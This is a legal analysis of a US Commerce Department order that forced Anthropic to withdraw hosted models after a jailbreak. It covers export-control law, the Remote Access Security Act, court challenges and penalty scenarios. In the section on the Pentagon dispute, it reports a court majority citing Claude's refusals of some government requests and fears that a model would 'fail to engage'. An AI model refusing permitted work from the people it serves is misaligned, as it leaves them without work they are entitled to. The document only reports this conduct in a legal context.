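Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak lets someone do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily others could find the technique. On Anthropic's evidence, the June jailbreak would score very low on the first measure. Officials might have disagreed, but if the scale had existed then, both sides would have been using the same criteria.

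### How well the order worked

The shutdown came about a day after Jassy's warning and less than five hours after the letter. The government can therefore get a hosted model withdrawn in an evening if the developer switches it off. Anthropic's compliance doesn't show that the order was lawful, because the company obeyed under threat of prosecution while objecting to the process. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

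The order's breadth is harder to defend. One of the rules that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. Commerce could have named only the countries it was worried about, but Anthropic was already keeping foreign adversaries out, so a narrower order might have changed almost nothing. It would also have left both models running, so officials who wanted a shutdown needed the broad order.

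Commerce did not put the letter through an interagency review. Kessler said it didn't have to, because an is-informed letter doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review export licence applications. Skipping the review saved time, but no other department had to test the reasoning before hundreds of millions of people lost access to the model.

Lifting the order took many more people. The NSA, the Treasury, the national cyber director and the White House science office joined the technical discussions, and agency heads gradually approved Anthropic's changes. One source told Axios that this was far more agencies than anyone would expect for a single technical issue. Even after the first models came back, it wasn't clear exactly how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns, so another developer that received such a letter would know which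 agencies to contact but not what changes would satisfy them.

The release did not rule out another order. In the prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic warned that the government could take similar action again and that this could seriously damage the company's reputation whatever the outcome, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

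## Whether giving access to a model counts as an export

Export control law avoids two of IEEPA's obstacles because it doesn't require the government to declare an emergency and doesn't contain the informational-materials exemption. But its main controls apply to exports and to later transfers of the same items abroad. It is far from clear that anything is exported when an engineer in Munich types a question into a model in Virginia and reads the answer.

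### From emergency power to permanent law

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the government control exports of items with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. These cover physical goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to make or use another item. Whether an exporter needs a licence can depend on the item, the destination, the buyer or the intended use. Wilful violators face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

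For most of the previous 24 years, the same regulations had depended on IEEPA. Congress let the earlier statute, the Export Administration Act of 1979, lapse in August 1994 and revived it only from November 2000 to August 2001. President Clinton declared a national emergency over the lapse, President Bush declared another in 2001, and annual renewals kept the regulations in force until Congress passed ECRA. ECRA has no expiry date, so officials using it don't face a deadline like the Defense Production Act's on 11 December.

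Because of this shared history, Commerce might try to borrow from sanctions law, where the Treasury already uses IEEPA to cut Russians off from some cloud services. Harvard Law Review doubts that this would work, because IEEPA covers "transactions" and ECRA's narrower word, "export", may not cover the same services.

Commerce's fastest tool is the is-informed letter, which ECRA expressly authorises (50 U.S.C. 4813(a)(15)). According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that export semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a broader public rule. Nvidia received letters as recently as last year, according to HSF Kramer (2026). Those companies were shipping hardware, so there was no question that they were exporting.

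### The two grounds in the June letter

Lutnick cited two provisions in his letter to Anthropic. One, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets Commerce require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

The government's best defence of a worldwide order under this rule is that spies hide their identities, so an account opened in Lisbon could easily be used on behalf of someone in Beijing. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the government's fear some factual basis. But Harvard Law Review points out that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses he had in mind. The risk that some customers are spies is also a weak reason to treat every foreign customer as one.

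His other ground was 50 U.S.C. 4817, which concerns "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. It works in stages:

1. Several agencies together identify a technology. They must consider how far other countries have developed it and whether controls would hurt American research.
2. The public gets notice and a chance to comment.
3. Commerce sets controls on exports of the technology. These can include interim controls, and Congress gave is-informed letters as an example.

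The mention of is-informed letters helps the government because it shows that Congress expected Commerce to act quickly in some cases. AI was also on Commerce's 2018 list of possible emerging technologies. But the interim controls are for technology that the agencies have already identified. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public notice process first, and if not, why it thought it could skip that process. In their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked for the evidence behind the military-intelligence finding.

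Kessler, the head of BIS, partly answered this in July when he said such letters don't need other departments' approval. That fairly describes how BIS uses 744.22, but it is a weaker answer under section 4817, where the interagency work is part of the power itself. The government could argue that an interim control would be pointless if it had to wait for public comments, but Congress could have meant interim controls to fill the gap between identifying a technology and finishing the detailed rules.

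Both provisions give Commerce a reason to require a licence for an export, but they leave the main problem unsolved because neither turns anything into an export. Anthropic might have been exporting the model's weights, its individual answers, or access to the running model.

### The weights

If Anthropic sent the weights of Mythos 5 to an office in London, it would be transmitting a file out of the United States, and few lawyers would dispute that this was an export. Rozenshtein calls the weights the cleanest fit for export control law.

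The government has put export controls on model weights before. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to the control list, as entry 4E091. Exporting them to any country would have required a licence. The entry excluded published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best published one, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) believed at the time that no existing model met the criteria.

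The Trump administration never enforced that rule, and last month BIS deleted the entry, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) records. An official who wanted to control weights today would need an is-informed letter or a new entry. Mayer Brown suggests the 0Y521 series, a category for items that Commerce wants to control before it has chosen a permanent classification. Commerce has already used this category for AI, in January 2020, to control software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images.

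A developer might reply that weights aren't "technology". ECRA defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick never identified that item. The government could instead call the weights software, because sending software abroad is also an export.

That fallback could weaken Commerce's control over access inside the United States. The regulations also restrict deemed exports, in which a company releases technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Commerce treats this as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. But the rule doesn't cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't readily read. Weights look much more like object code than source code. If a judge agreed, Commerce could stop Anthropic from sending the weights to London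 but not from letting a French engineer in San Francisco work with them.

If weights count as technology, a valid control would apply to that engineer and to any other foreign person at the developer who handles the weights. It would also apply to copies in foreign data centres, so the developer would need a licence to put one in a cloud company's data centre in Frankfurt. But the control would not cut off ordinary users. The cloud company could serve its German customers from Virginia instead, since the weights would then stay in the United States.

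### The answers

The model's answers do leave the country, as when the firm in Munich receives its tax summary. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers might themselves count as technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use an item the regulations already control.

Since 2022, US export regulations have controlled certain tools for delivering "intrusion software", along with technology for developing it. If a model wrote working attack code for a customer abroad, the government could argue that the model's developer had exported something on the control list. It wouldn't have to argue that access to the model is itself an export, because the customer would have received the code.

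This is probably the government's best way to reach ordinary users, but it would support a much narrower order than the one in June. The intrusion-software controls don't cover information shared to get a vulnerability fixed, and exporters can send many of the controlled items to allied countries without applying for a licence. Most of a model's answers have nothing to do with hacking. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick named the models in his letter rather than any of their outputs, and did not specify which controlled items the outputs could help someone build.

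Commerce could still argue that a complete ban on serving foreigners is the only safe course, because the developer's filters don't work and some controlled answers are certain to get through. Suppose a developer sends foreign users a billion answers a month and its filters miss controlled code in one of every ten million. That would be 100 unlicensed exports a month, each with a maximum civil penalty of more than $300,000. A developer facing those penalties might well cut off foreign users without being ordered to.

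Rozenshtein thinks a blanket ban would need a preventive justification of this kind, and that the justification would depend on how well the filters work, which is disputed. If they work well, the justification fails. If they don't, a judge might ask why Commerce didn't just order the developer to withhold attack code from foreigners. That order would cover dangerous requests from the Munich firm, and perhaps from the French student in Boston, but not their other requests. A developer might comply by blocking attack code for everyone, and Americans would then lose a little of what the model can do.

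### Access to the running model

Lutnick's order depended mostly on the third theory, that letting a foreigner use the model counts as exporting it. ECRA defines an export as sending an item out of the United States "in any manner", and the government would argue that this covers sending the model's abilities. Mythos 5 is dangerous because of what it can do, and a foreign intelligence agency with an account can use it to find vulnerabilities without ever possessing the model file. A law that protected only the file would therefore leave most of the danger in place.

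Under the export regulations, a deemed export to a foreign person inside the United States requires a "release" of technology or source code. A release happens when someone inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology or source code, or when people exchange it in speech or writing. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" isn't necessarily a release. For example, a foreign visitor who walks past a machine in a factory doesn't learn how to build one. BIS also said that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal anything.

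A chatbot user learns even less about the model than the visitor does about the machine. According to the Harvard Law Review, it is "a considerable stretch" to treat a prompt and its answer as a release of the technology behind them.

For users abroad, the closest comparison is cloud computing. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that using software remotely is not an export if the provider doesn't transfer the technology or source code. Mayer Brown reports that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that BIS still has them on its website. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the guidance's reasoning that the provider isn't "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

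The government could argue that these opinions do not apply to AI models. A company that rents ordinary computing power does its own work on someone else's machine, while a model supplies skill that the customer may not have. This difference is real, but it concerns what the customer gains, and the opinions were based on what the provider sends.

The government's cleverest reply to all this relies on distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese labs such as DeepSeek do this. The argument is that if enough answers amount to a copy of the model, giving people access to it is a slow way of releasing it.

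The regulations already deal with a similar problem in ordinary software. With effort, an engineer can recover something like the source code from object code, yet Commerce excludes object code from the deemed-export rule. Harvard Law Review argues that access to a model likewise shouldn't count as a release just because the model could be distilled. This comparison works best for the student in Boston. Sending object code abroad is still an export, so the cloud opinions are more useful for the firm in Munich.

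Distillation takes a huge number of answers, so a student who asks for help with her essays is not distilling the model. At most, the argument would justify limits on heavy users or a duty to detect suspicious accounts. It would also apply in principle to every leading American model, and nobody has suggested that all their developers have been exporting illegally for years.

Commerce may not get the deference that judges sometimes give to an agency's reading of its own regulations. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court limited this deference to regulations that are genuinely ambiguous, and warned against it where a new reading would unfairly surprise people who relied on the old one. A private letter that abruptly contradicts three published opinions looks like a good example of unfair surprise.

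Commerce might do better to avoid the question of what counts as an export and rely on another of its rules, 15 C.F.R. 744.6, which applies whether or not any item crosses a border. It forbids Americans to "support" military-intelligence users in the same listed countries without a licence, and support includes performing a service that they know may help those users. Commerce can send is-informed letters under this rule too, so it could order a developer to close the accounts of suspected Chinese intelligence fronts on fairly solid legal ground. But the order would cover only customers with some plausible link to those intelligence services, and it would be hard to extend it to all customers worldwide.

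If a court accepted that access is an export, the control could cover every foreign person, in the United States or abroad, including the developer's foreign staff. Because Lutnick's letter also covered sending the model "to any destination worldwide", the control could even apply to an American who used the model on holiday in Rome. It would not apply to Americans using the model in the United States.

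### Software that anyone can get

The regulations don't apply to published technology or software. Under 15 C.F.R. 734.7, technology or software is published when it is made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for instance on a public website. Harvard Law Review says Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exclusion because Fable 5 was on general release.

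The exclusion fits a hosted model poorly, because the developer has published a way to use the model but not the model itself. Nobody outside Anthropic had a copy of Fable 5 to pass on. The exclusion fits Mythos 5 even less well, because Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations.

The exclusion is still awkward for the government. If giving people access to Fable 5 releases it, then Anthropic had released it to the general public three days before Lutnick's letter, and the government would have to explain why this wasn't publication. Its best answer is that Anthropic's terms restrict who can use the model and what they can do with it. That is probably enough, though the argument is somewhat strained, because the government would have to claim that access reveals enough of the model to count as an export but not enough to count as publication.

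Once a developer posts a model's weights for anyone to download and share, the weights fall outside the regulations. The Biden administration kept this exclusion even when it controlled closed weights. Some developers attach licence terms that limit what people may do with the weights, and weights released under those terms might not qualify for the exclusion. Commerce could also write an exception for weights, as it did in 2020 for certain files for 3D-printing guns, which stay controlled even after someone posts them online. Such an exception would do little about copies already abroad.

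An is-informed letter would therefore be most useful just before a developer publishes a model's weights. The weights are then still an unpublished file that foreigners are about to receive, so the government's claim that there is an export is much stronger than it was in June. The developer would answer that publishing the weights would take them outside the regulations, and that the government was censoring a publication in advance.

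### What the Remote Access Security Act suggests

Congress has considered whether export law should cover remote use. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, five months before the letter to Anthropic. The vote was 369 to 22, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*.

The House text of the *Remote Access Security Act* defines "remote access" as a foreign person's access, through the internet or another network, to a controlled item located elsewhere. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that using the item could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. The bill then adds remote access to the powers in ECRA one by one, including the clause that lets Commerce send is-informed letters. If the weights were a controlled item, the bill would cover both the firm in Munich and the student in Boston, because they would be using a file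 in Virginia. The bill would have given the June letter the authority it seemed to lack.

A developer will likely argue that Congress would not bother to grant a power Commerce already had. Members' speeches in the Congressional Record give this argument some support. Mike Lawler, the bill's sponsor, said that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". Bill Huizenga, a subcommittee chair, said of controlled technology that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either".

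Still, the bill has passed only one chamber, and courts are wary of using such a bill to interpret a statute that an earlier Congress wrote. Gabe Amo, who led the debate for the Democrats, said only that current law does not "explicitly" cover remote access, which leaves room for the view that it does so implicitly. The members also mostly discussed Chinese companies renting advanced chips, rather than people chatting with a model. The steel case was different because Congress had voted down the power that President Truman later claimed, whereas here the House voted in favour and the Senate hasn't voted.

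BIS's own conduct is better evidence. WilmerHale reports that BIS lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it could not regulate remote access without a change in the law. Together with the three advisory opinions, this suggests that until June BIS read its regulations much as Anthropic's defenders do now. A judge would not have to treat that as an admission, but the government would need a good explanation for changing its interpretation.

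The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, as did a companion bill from Senator David McCormick. WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act* lists the companion as introduced in December 2025. Neither bill had become law by mid-November 2026, and both will expire unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

### The November rule on chips

Kessler told Congress in July that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models. Commerce does not appear to have published any since. But it did issue a rule on remote access to chips without waiting for the Senate to act, and that rule took effect on 19 November.

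The rule applies to data centres abroad that provide more than a certain amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) estimates the threshold at 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Anyone who exports advanced chips to such a data centre needs a licence. If a data centre already has the chips and starts serving a Chinese company on that scale, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips, even though they haven't moved.

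This theory differs from the one in June. BIS is attaching conditions to hardware that it undoubtedly controls, and the remote service triggers those conditions. It isn't saying that computing power is itself an export. WilmerHale still doubts that ECRA authorises every part of the rule. But the link to exported hardware gives the government a solid argument for its authority, and it had no comparable link when it ordered Anthropic to stop serving a model from American servers.

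The rule affects models indirectly. According to Holland & Knight, BIS explained that a data centre can trigger it by renting chips to a customer that provides AI models to a Chinese company. If an American developer rented 1,000 H100s in Malaysia and used them all to serve a model to a firm in Shanghai, the data centre would probably need a licence. The rule would not apply if the developer served the same firm from Virginia, because chips in an American data centre haven't been exported.

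Developers may worry more about how BIS treats its past guidance than about the rule itself. BIS now claims that some of this remote computing has been illegal since 2023, under an older rule that the industry had read differently, and it invites companies to report their own violations. It could do the same with models. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), and BIS could say more in the final version.

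### Which withdrawals export law supports

Of the five commands that "withdraw the model" can mean, export law gives solid support to only part of one or two.

| Command | Support in export law |
|---|---|
| Stop serving everyone | None |
| Stop serving foreigners | Doubtful for a complete ban; better for attack code, or for customers linked to hostile intelligence services |
| Stop internal use | Foreign staff only, and most clearly those who handle the weights |
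| Secure or delete the model weights | Good for keeping unpublished weights from foreigners; none for deletion |
| Stop further training | None, though Commerce could restrict foreign staff and any copies of the weights abroad |

Commerce's authority is therefore strongest over exports of model weights. It can probably stop a developer from sending weights to another country, which matters a great deal if officials fear theft or copying. Such an order would also be the least visible to the public, because the developer's customers could keep using the model.

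None of the theories covers an American in the United States. Americans lost access in June only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreign users, and that could change quickly. While the June order was in force, Anthropic updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. If it now collects that data reliably, it could obey a similar order by closing foreign users' accounts, and officials who also wanted to cut off Americans would need another law.

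## Challenging or defying an order in court

A developer that receives a withdrawal order can obey it, obey it while suing, or keep the model running and argue later that the order was void. Anthropic obeyed the June order within five hours, before any lawyer could have given it a confident opinion on the export rules.

A developer that disobeys an agency's order generally has a good defence if the order turns out to be unlawful, but it may not find out for years whether it was. Disobeying a judge's injunction is riskier, because a person can go to prison for contempt even if a higher court later finds that the judge was wrong.

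### Penalties and access to the courts

People usually sue federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's powers or skips a required procedure. Orders issued under ECRA, the export control statute, cannot be challenged under the APA. ECRA's penalties are also far heavier than those in the Defense Production Act.

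| | Defense Production Act, Title I | IEEPA | ECRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty per violation | None, but a judge can order compliance | About $375,000 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater | The same, plus possible loss of export privileges |
| Maximum criminal penalty | $10,000 fine and one year in prison | $1 million fine and 20 years in prison | $1 million fine and 20 years in prison |
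| Judicial review under the APA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claims available without the APA | Ultra vires, due process, taking of property | The same | The same |

Congress set the fixed civil penalty at $250,000 in IEEPA and $300,000 in ECRA, and inflation adjustments have since raised both to roughly $375,000. Prosecutors can prove a wilful violation fairly easily when the order was addressed to the company by name.

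The Defense Production Act exempts its regulations from the Administrative Procedure Act's chapter on agency procedure, sections 551 to 559 (50 U.S.C. 4559), but exempts nothing from the chapter on judicial review, which starts at section 701. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act contains no exemption, and Judge Nichols applied the Administrative Procedure Act when he reviewed the TikTok rules in 2020. That act doesn't cover the President personally, so under either law a developer would sue the department carrying out his order.

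Under ECRA, by contrast, Commerce's functions "shall not be subject to" sections 551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706 of the APA, according to 50 U.S.C. 4821, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024). Those sections contain Congress's consent to lawsuits against agencies and require judges to set aside arbitrary decisions. The main exception entitles a company to a formal hearing before Commerce fines it, which is little use to a developer that has already obeyed the order.

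In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, called the earlier export statute's version of this exemption unnecessary and urged its repeal. It accepted that exports were a sensitive subject, but thought Congress could design judicial review to limit the burden on foreign policy. Congress still included the exemption in the 2018 Act.

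Section 4821 is a serious problem for a developer in Anthropic's position. The most natural complaints about the June order are that Commerce showed no evidence, ignored narrower options and cut off far too many people. These are standard APA arguments, but the section stops a judge from hearing them as APA claims.

### Arguments that survive the exemption

The developer could still bring an ultra vires claim, arguing that Commerce acted outside any power Congress gave it. Discussing a procurement law with its own limit on review, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) explain in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that a bar on reviewing actions taken under a statute doesn't protect actions the statute never authorised.

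The Supreme Court has made such claims very hard to win. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), it compared them to a "Hail Mary pass" and held that they can succeed only if the agency violated a specific prohibition in a statute. An ordinary mistake about what a law means isn't enough.

A developer could base an ultra vires claim on the prohibitions in IEEPA's informational-materials exemption or in the Defense Production Act's limits on controlling civilian markets. The claim is weakest under ECRA, where a developer would most need it, because ECRA has no clause forbidding Commerce to treat access to a running model as an export. The developer would have to argue from the definition of "export", and a judge might well call that an ordinary dispute about interpretation.

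Anthropic has already lost a claim of this kind. In the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on most of its challenge to the Pentagon's blacklisting, but not on its claim that President Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using Claude. She noted that Anthropic had mentioned the procurement statutes only in passing and hadn't shown that Trump clearly exceeded his background constitutional authority. A challenge to a withdrawal order might do better, because a President has more natural authority over what the government buys than over what a company sells to the public. The steel seizure case is also a much closer precedent for a ban on private sales than for an order to stop government use.

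The developer might get a fuller hearing on the meaning of "export" by defying the order than by challenging it, though few executives would risk prosecution for that. A prosecutor would have to prove that an unlicensed export took place, and the judge would have to decide what the word means. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a prosecution under the earlier export statute, a federal appeals court said that defendants could still argue that Commerce had exceeded its authority, even though that statute had a similar bar on judicial review.

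Courts can also still hear constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that Congress must speak clearly to bar them, and section 4821 doesn't mention them. The most useful one here is due process, the Fifth Amendment right to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away liberty or property. Judges weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistake that a hearing might prevent, and the burden a hearing would place on the government.

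In a genuine emergency, the government can act first and hold a hearing afterwards. Commerce would argue that the jailbreak created such an emergency in June. Anthropic would respond that officials had time for hours of phone calls and could have put their evidence in writing. Anthropic might also struggle to show that it had a protected interest, since courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreigners, so its better argument would be the loss of its American customers.

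A developer could win a due process challenge, and with it the right to a hearing, while its model stayed offline. In *Hesai*, decided in August 2026, the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had wrongly failed to notify a company before labelling it a Chinese military company. As Lin notes, the judges sent the case back to the Pentagon without cancelling the label.

Finally, a developer could claim that the government had taken its property and owed it compensation. The Court of Federal Claims would hear this claim and could award money but not lift the order. The wartime gold mine case suggests that the developer would lose if the order only suspended a service. The claim also conflicts with the developer's other claims, because courts generally require a taking to have been authorised, and the developer would be arguing that the order was not.

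### Asking a judge to suspend the order

A final ruling takes months, so a developer would ask for a preliminary injunction, which suspends the order while the case continues. It would have to show that it was likely to win, that it was likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favoured an injunction, two factors that judges treat as one when the opponent is the government. For faster relief, it could ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within days or hours but normally lasts no more than two weeks.

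Irreparable harm may be the easiest requirement to meet. Lost revenue doesn't usually count, because a court can award damages later, but a company often can't recover damages from the federal government. In the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026), issued on 8 April, three judges accepted that Anthropic's losses from one of the Pentagon's designations were irreparable for this reason.

The judges still refused to suspend the designation. They called Anthropic's losses "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and gave more weight to the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war. They didn't decide whether Anthropic was likely to win, although they thought it had raised substantial challenges. A developer with a good legal case can therefore lose at this stage if the court gives more weight to national security than to the developer's financial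 losses.

Some of that reasoning wouldn't apply to a withdrawal order. Suspending the designation would have made the Pentagon keep dealing with a supplier it didn't want, whereas suspending the June order would only have let private customers use a model again. But the government would say that the judge was putting a cyber weapon back online. A judge with a few days to read the papers couldn't easily tell whether that was true. Wrongly restoring a dangerous model would also make the judge look much worse than leaving a safe one offline for another two weeks, so I suspect many judges would wait before suspending a withdrawal order.

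Even when courts defer to the government, they don't accept everything it asserts. In 2021, federal judges in Washington suspended the Pentagon's designations of two Chinese companies, Xiaomi and Luokung. The Pentagon had given Luokung no notice, explanation or opportunity to respond, according to Endrias and Rozenshtein. But both companies relied on the APA, which couldn't be used to challenge an export order.

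### Two courts and one blacklisting

The best evidence of how judges treat government action against an AI developer comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two procurement statutes. Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress had assigned challenges under one of those statutes to the D.C. Circuit.

| Date in 2026 | Northern District of California: 10 U.S.C. 3252 | D.C. Circuit: 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
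|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues | Anthropic sues |
| 26 March | Judge Lin grants a preliminary injunction | |
| 8 April | | Three judges refuse to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most claims | |
| 25 September | | The same three judges uphold the designation, 2 to 1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

Lin was unimpressed by the government's evidence. Its whole rationale was in a four-page memo, written after President Trump and Hegseth had already announced their decisions. The main concern in the memo was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government stopped defending the memo's claim. It argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version,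 although the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it.

On due process, Lin found that notice would have prevented the mistake about remote access, since Anthropic could have corrected it. She saw no emergency that justified skipping notice. Under the APA, she found that the designation exceeded the statute, which concerns sabotage by "an adversary", and that the stated reasons looked like a pretext. The day after the Pentagon finalised the designation, Emil Michael, the official who had written the memo, emailed Anthropic to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

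The D.C. Circuit majority saw the dispute very differently. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a risk, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. They noted that Claude had refused some government users' requests. Because Anthropic could train its restrictions into the model, they thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system would "fail to engage" when needed.

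The disagreement comes partly from the statutes. The statute before the D.C. Circuit covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training a model to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress was worried about threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company openly building safety limits into its product.

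But the courts also disagreed about issues that would arise under any statute. The D.C. Circuit excused the lack of advance notice because of urgency, noting that war with Iran began within days of the dispute, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On speech, Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought they had acted because the company refused a contract term.

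For now, Anthropic has won one case and lost the other. Lin made her injunction permanent and refused to delay it even for a week, but the other designation remains in force. Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case it lost, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Requests for rehearing usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also thinks the odds are better than usual, given the dissent and the conflict with Lin's decision.

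The two rulings suggest how much the choice of court could matter to a withdrawal order. If Commerce defended the June order with the evaluation Kessler described to Congress, a judge who thought like Lin would want to know when officials wrote it, whether Anthropic saw it, and why the officials had asked for a shutdown before sending the letter. A judge who followed Katsas would probably ask only whether the evaluation gave a reasonable official grounds for concern, which it might well have.

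Endrias and Rozenshtein confidently predicted in March that the designation would not survive in court. They were right about the statute they expected the Pentagon to use but wrong about the other statute. So developers' lawyers should probably be cautious about predicting that a judge would strike down an export order, even if its legal basis looks weak.

### The customer who sued

Anthropic appears not to have sued over the June order. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

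*Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States* tests the main weakness in the government's position. Legion's argument about informational materials is weak against an order that rests on ECRA alone. Its better argument, as the Harvard Law Review describes the complaint, is that letting someone use a model through the cloud isn't a "release" of its technology. But Legion faces the same bar on APA review as Anthropic would, so it may have to present that argument as an ultra vires claim.

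Legion also had to show standing, meaning that the order injured it and a court could fix the injury. It claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The government could reply that the order bound Anthropic, which chose to cut off Americans as well as foreigners, but this reply is weak because the Supreme Court accepted in the 2019 census case that people can sue over the predictable effects of a government decision on what others do. Anthropic's shutdown was predictable, and it was also intended if Lutnick did tell Amodei that a shutdown was the goal.

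Commerce lifted the order seven days after Legion filed its complaint, which left the court little time to rule. Lifting the order didn't automatically end the case, but it gave the government a strong argument that the case was moot, because the judge had no order left to cancel and Legion could use Fable 5 again.

Legion's best answer is that a defendant can't escape a ruling by stopping the challenged conduct. The government must show that the conduct can't reasonably be expected to happen again. Lin applied this rule against the Pentagon because it was still defending its actions and wouldn't agree to an injunction against them. Commerce also defended the June order afterwards, and officials have since threatened to use export controls against other AI companies.

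The government would answer that it lifted the order because Anthropic had fixed the safeguards, not to avoid a judge, and that a new order would depend on new facts. Legion could also invoke an exception for disputes that are too short to litigate and likely to recur. An 18-day order is easily short enough, but recurrence is harder to show because Legion would need to establish that the government was likely to take away a model that Legion itself relied on. No court appears to have ruled on whether the June order was lawful.

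### An invented case: 18 days and $10 million a day

Suppose a model earns $10 million a day, 40% of it from foreigners. The Commerce Department orders the developer to stop serving foreigners, then lifts the order after 18 days. All the figures except the 18 days are invented, and they leave out running costs and lost customers.

| Response | Revenue kept | Revenue lost | Civil penalty at twice foreign revenue |
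|---|---|---|---|
| Shut the model down for everyone | $0 | $180 million | $0 |
| Cut off foreigners only | $108 million | $72 million | $0, if the developer sorts users correctly |
| Defy the order | $180 million | $0 | Up to $144 million |

If the developer can't tell foreign users from American ones, it must choose between a full shutdown and defiance. On these numbers, defiance looks better, because the developer would come out $36 million ahead even if it were certain to pay a $144 million penalty. If it can tell them apart, defiance would bring in only an extra $72 million, so it would make financial sense only if the chance of that penalty were below 50%.

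The maximum penalty could be far more than $144 million, because the law allows roughly $375,000 per violation when that exceeds twice the transaction's value. If the $72 million came from 10,000 foreign customers who each paid $7,200, and each customer counted as one violation, the maximum would be $3.75 billion. Commerce would be unlikely to demand that much. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million, far below the maximum, for shipping Huawei hard drives worth more than $1.1 billion. Still, the developer couldn't count on a reduced penalty after openly ignoring a letter from the Commerce Secretary.

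The risk of criminal penalties affects the decision more than any of these figures. The $1 million fine is small, but executives could go to prison for up to 20 years. If their lawyers thought the order was 70% likely to be unlawful, the executives would still face a 30% chance that a judge would uphold it. Sincerely believing the order was unlawful might not protect them. Most people wouldn't take that risk for extra revenue, especially when it would belong to the shareholders.

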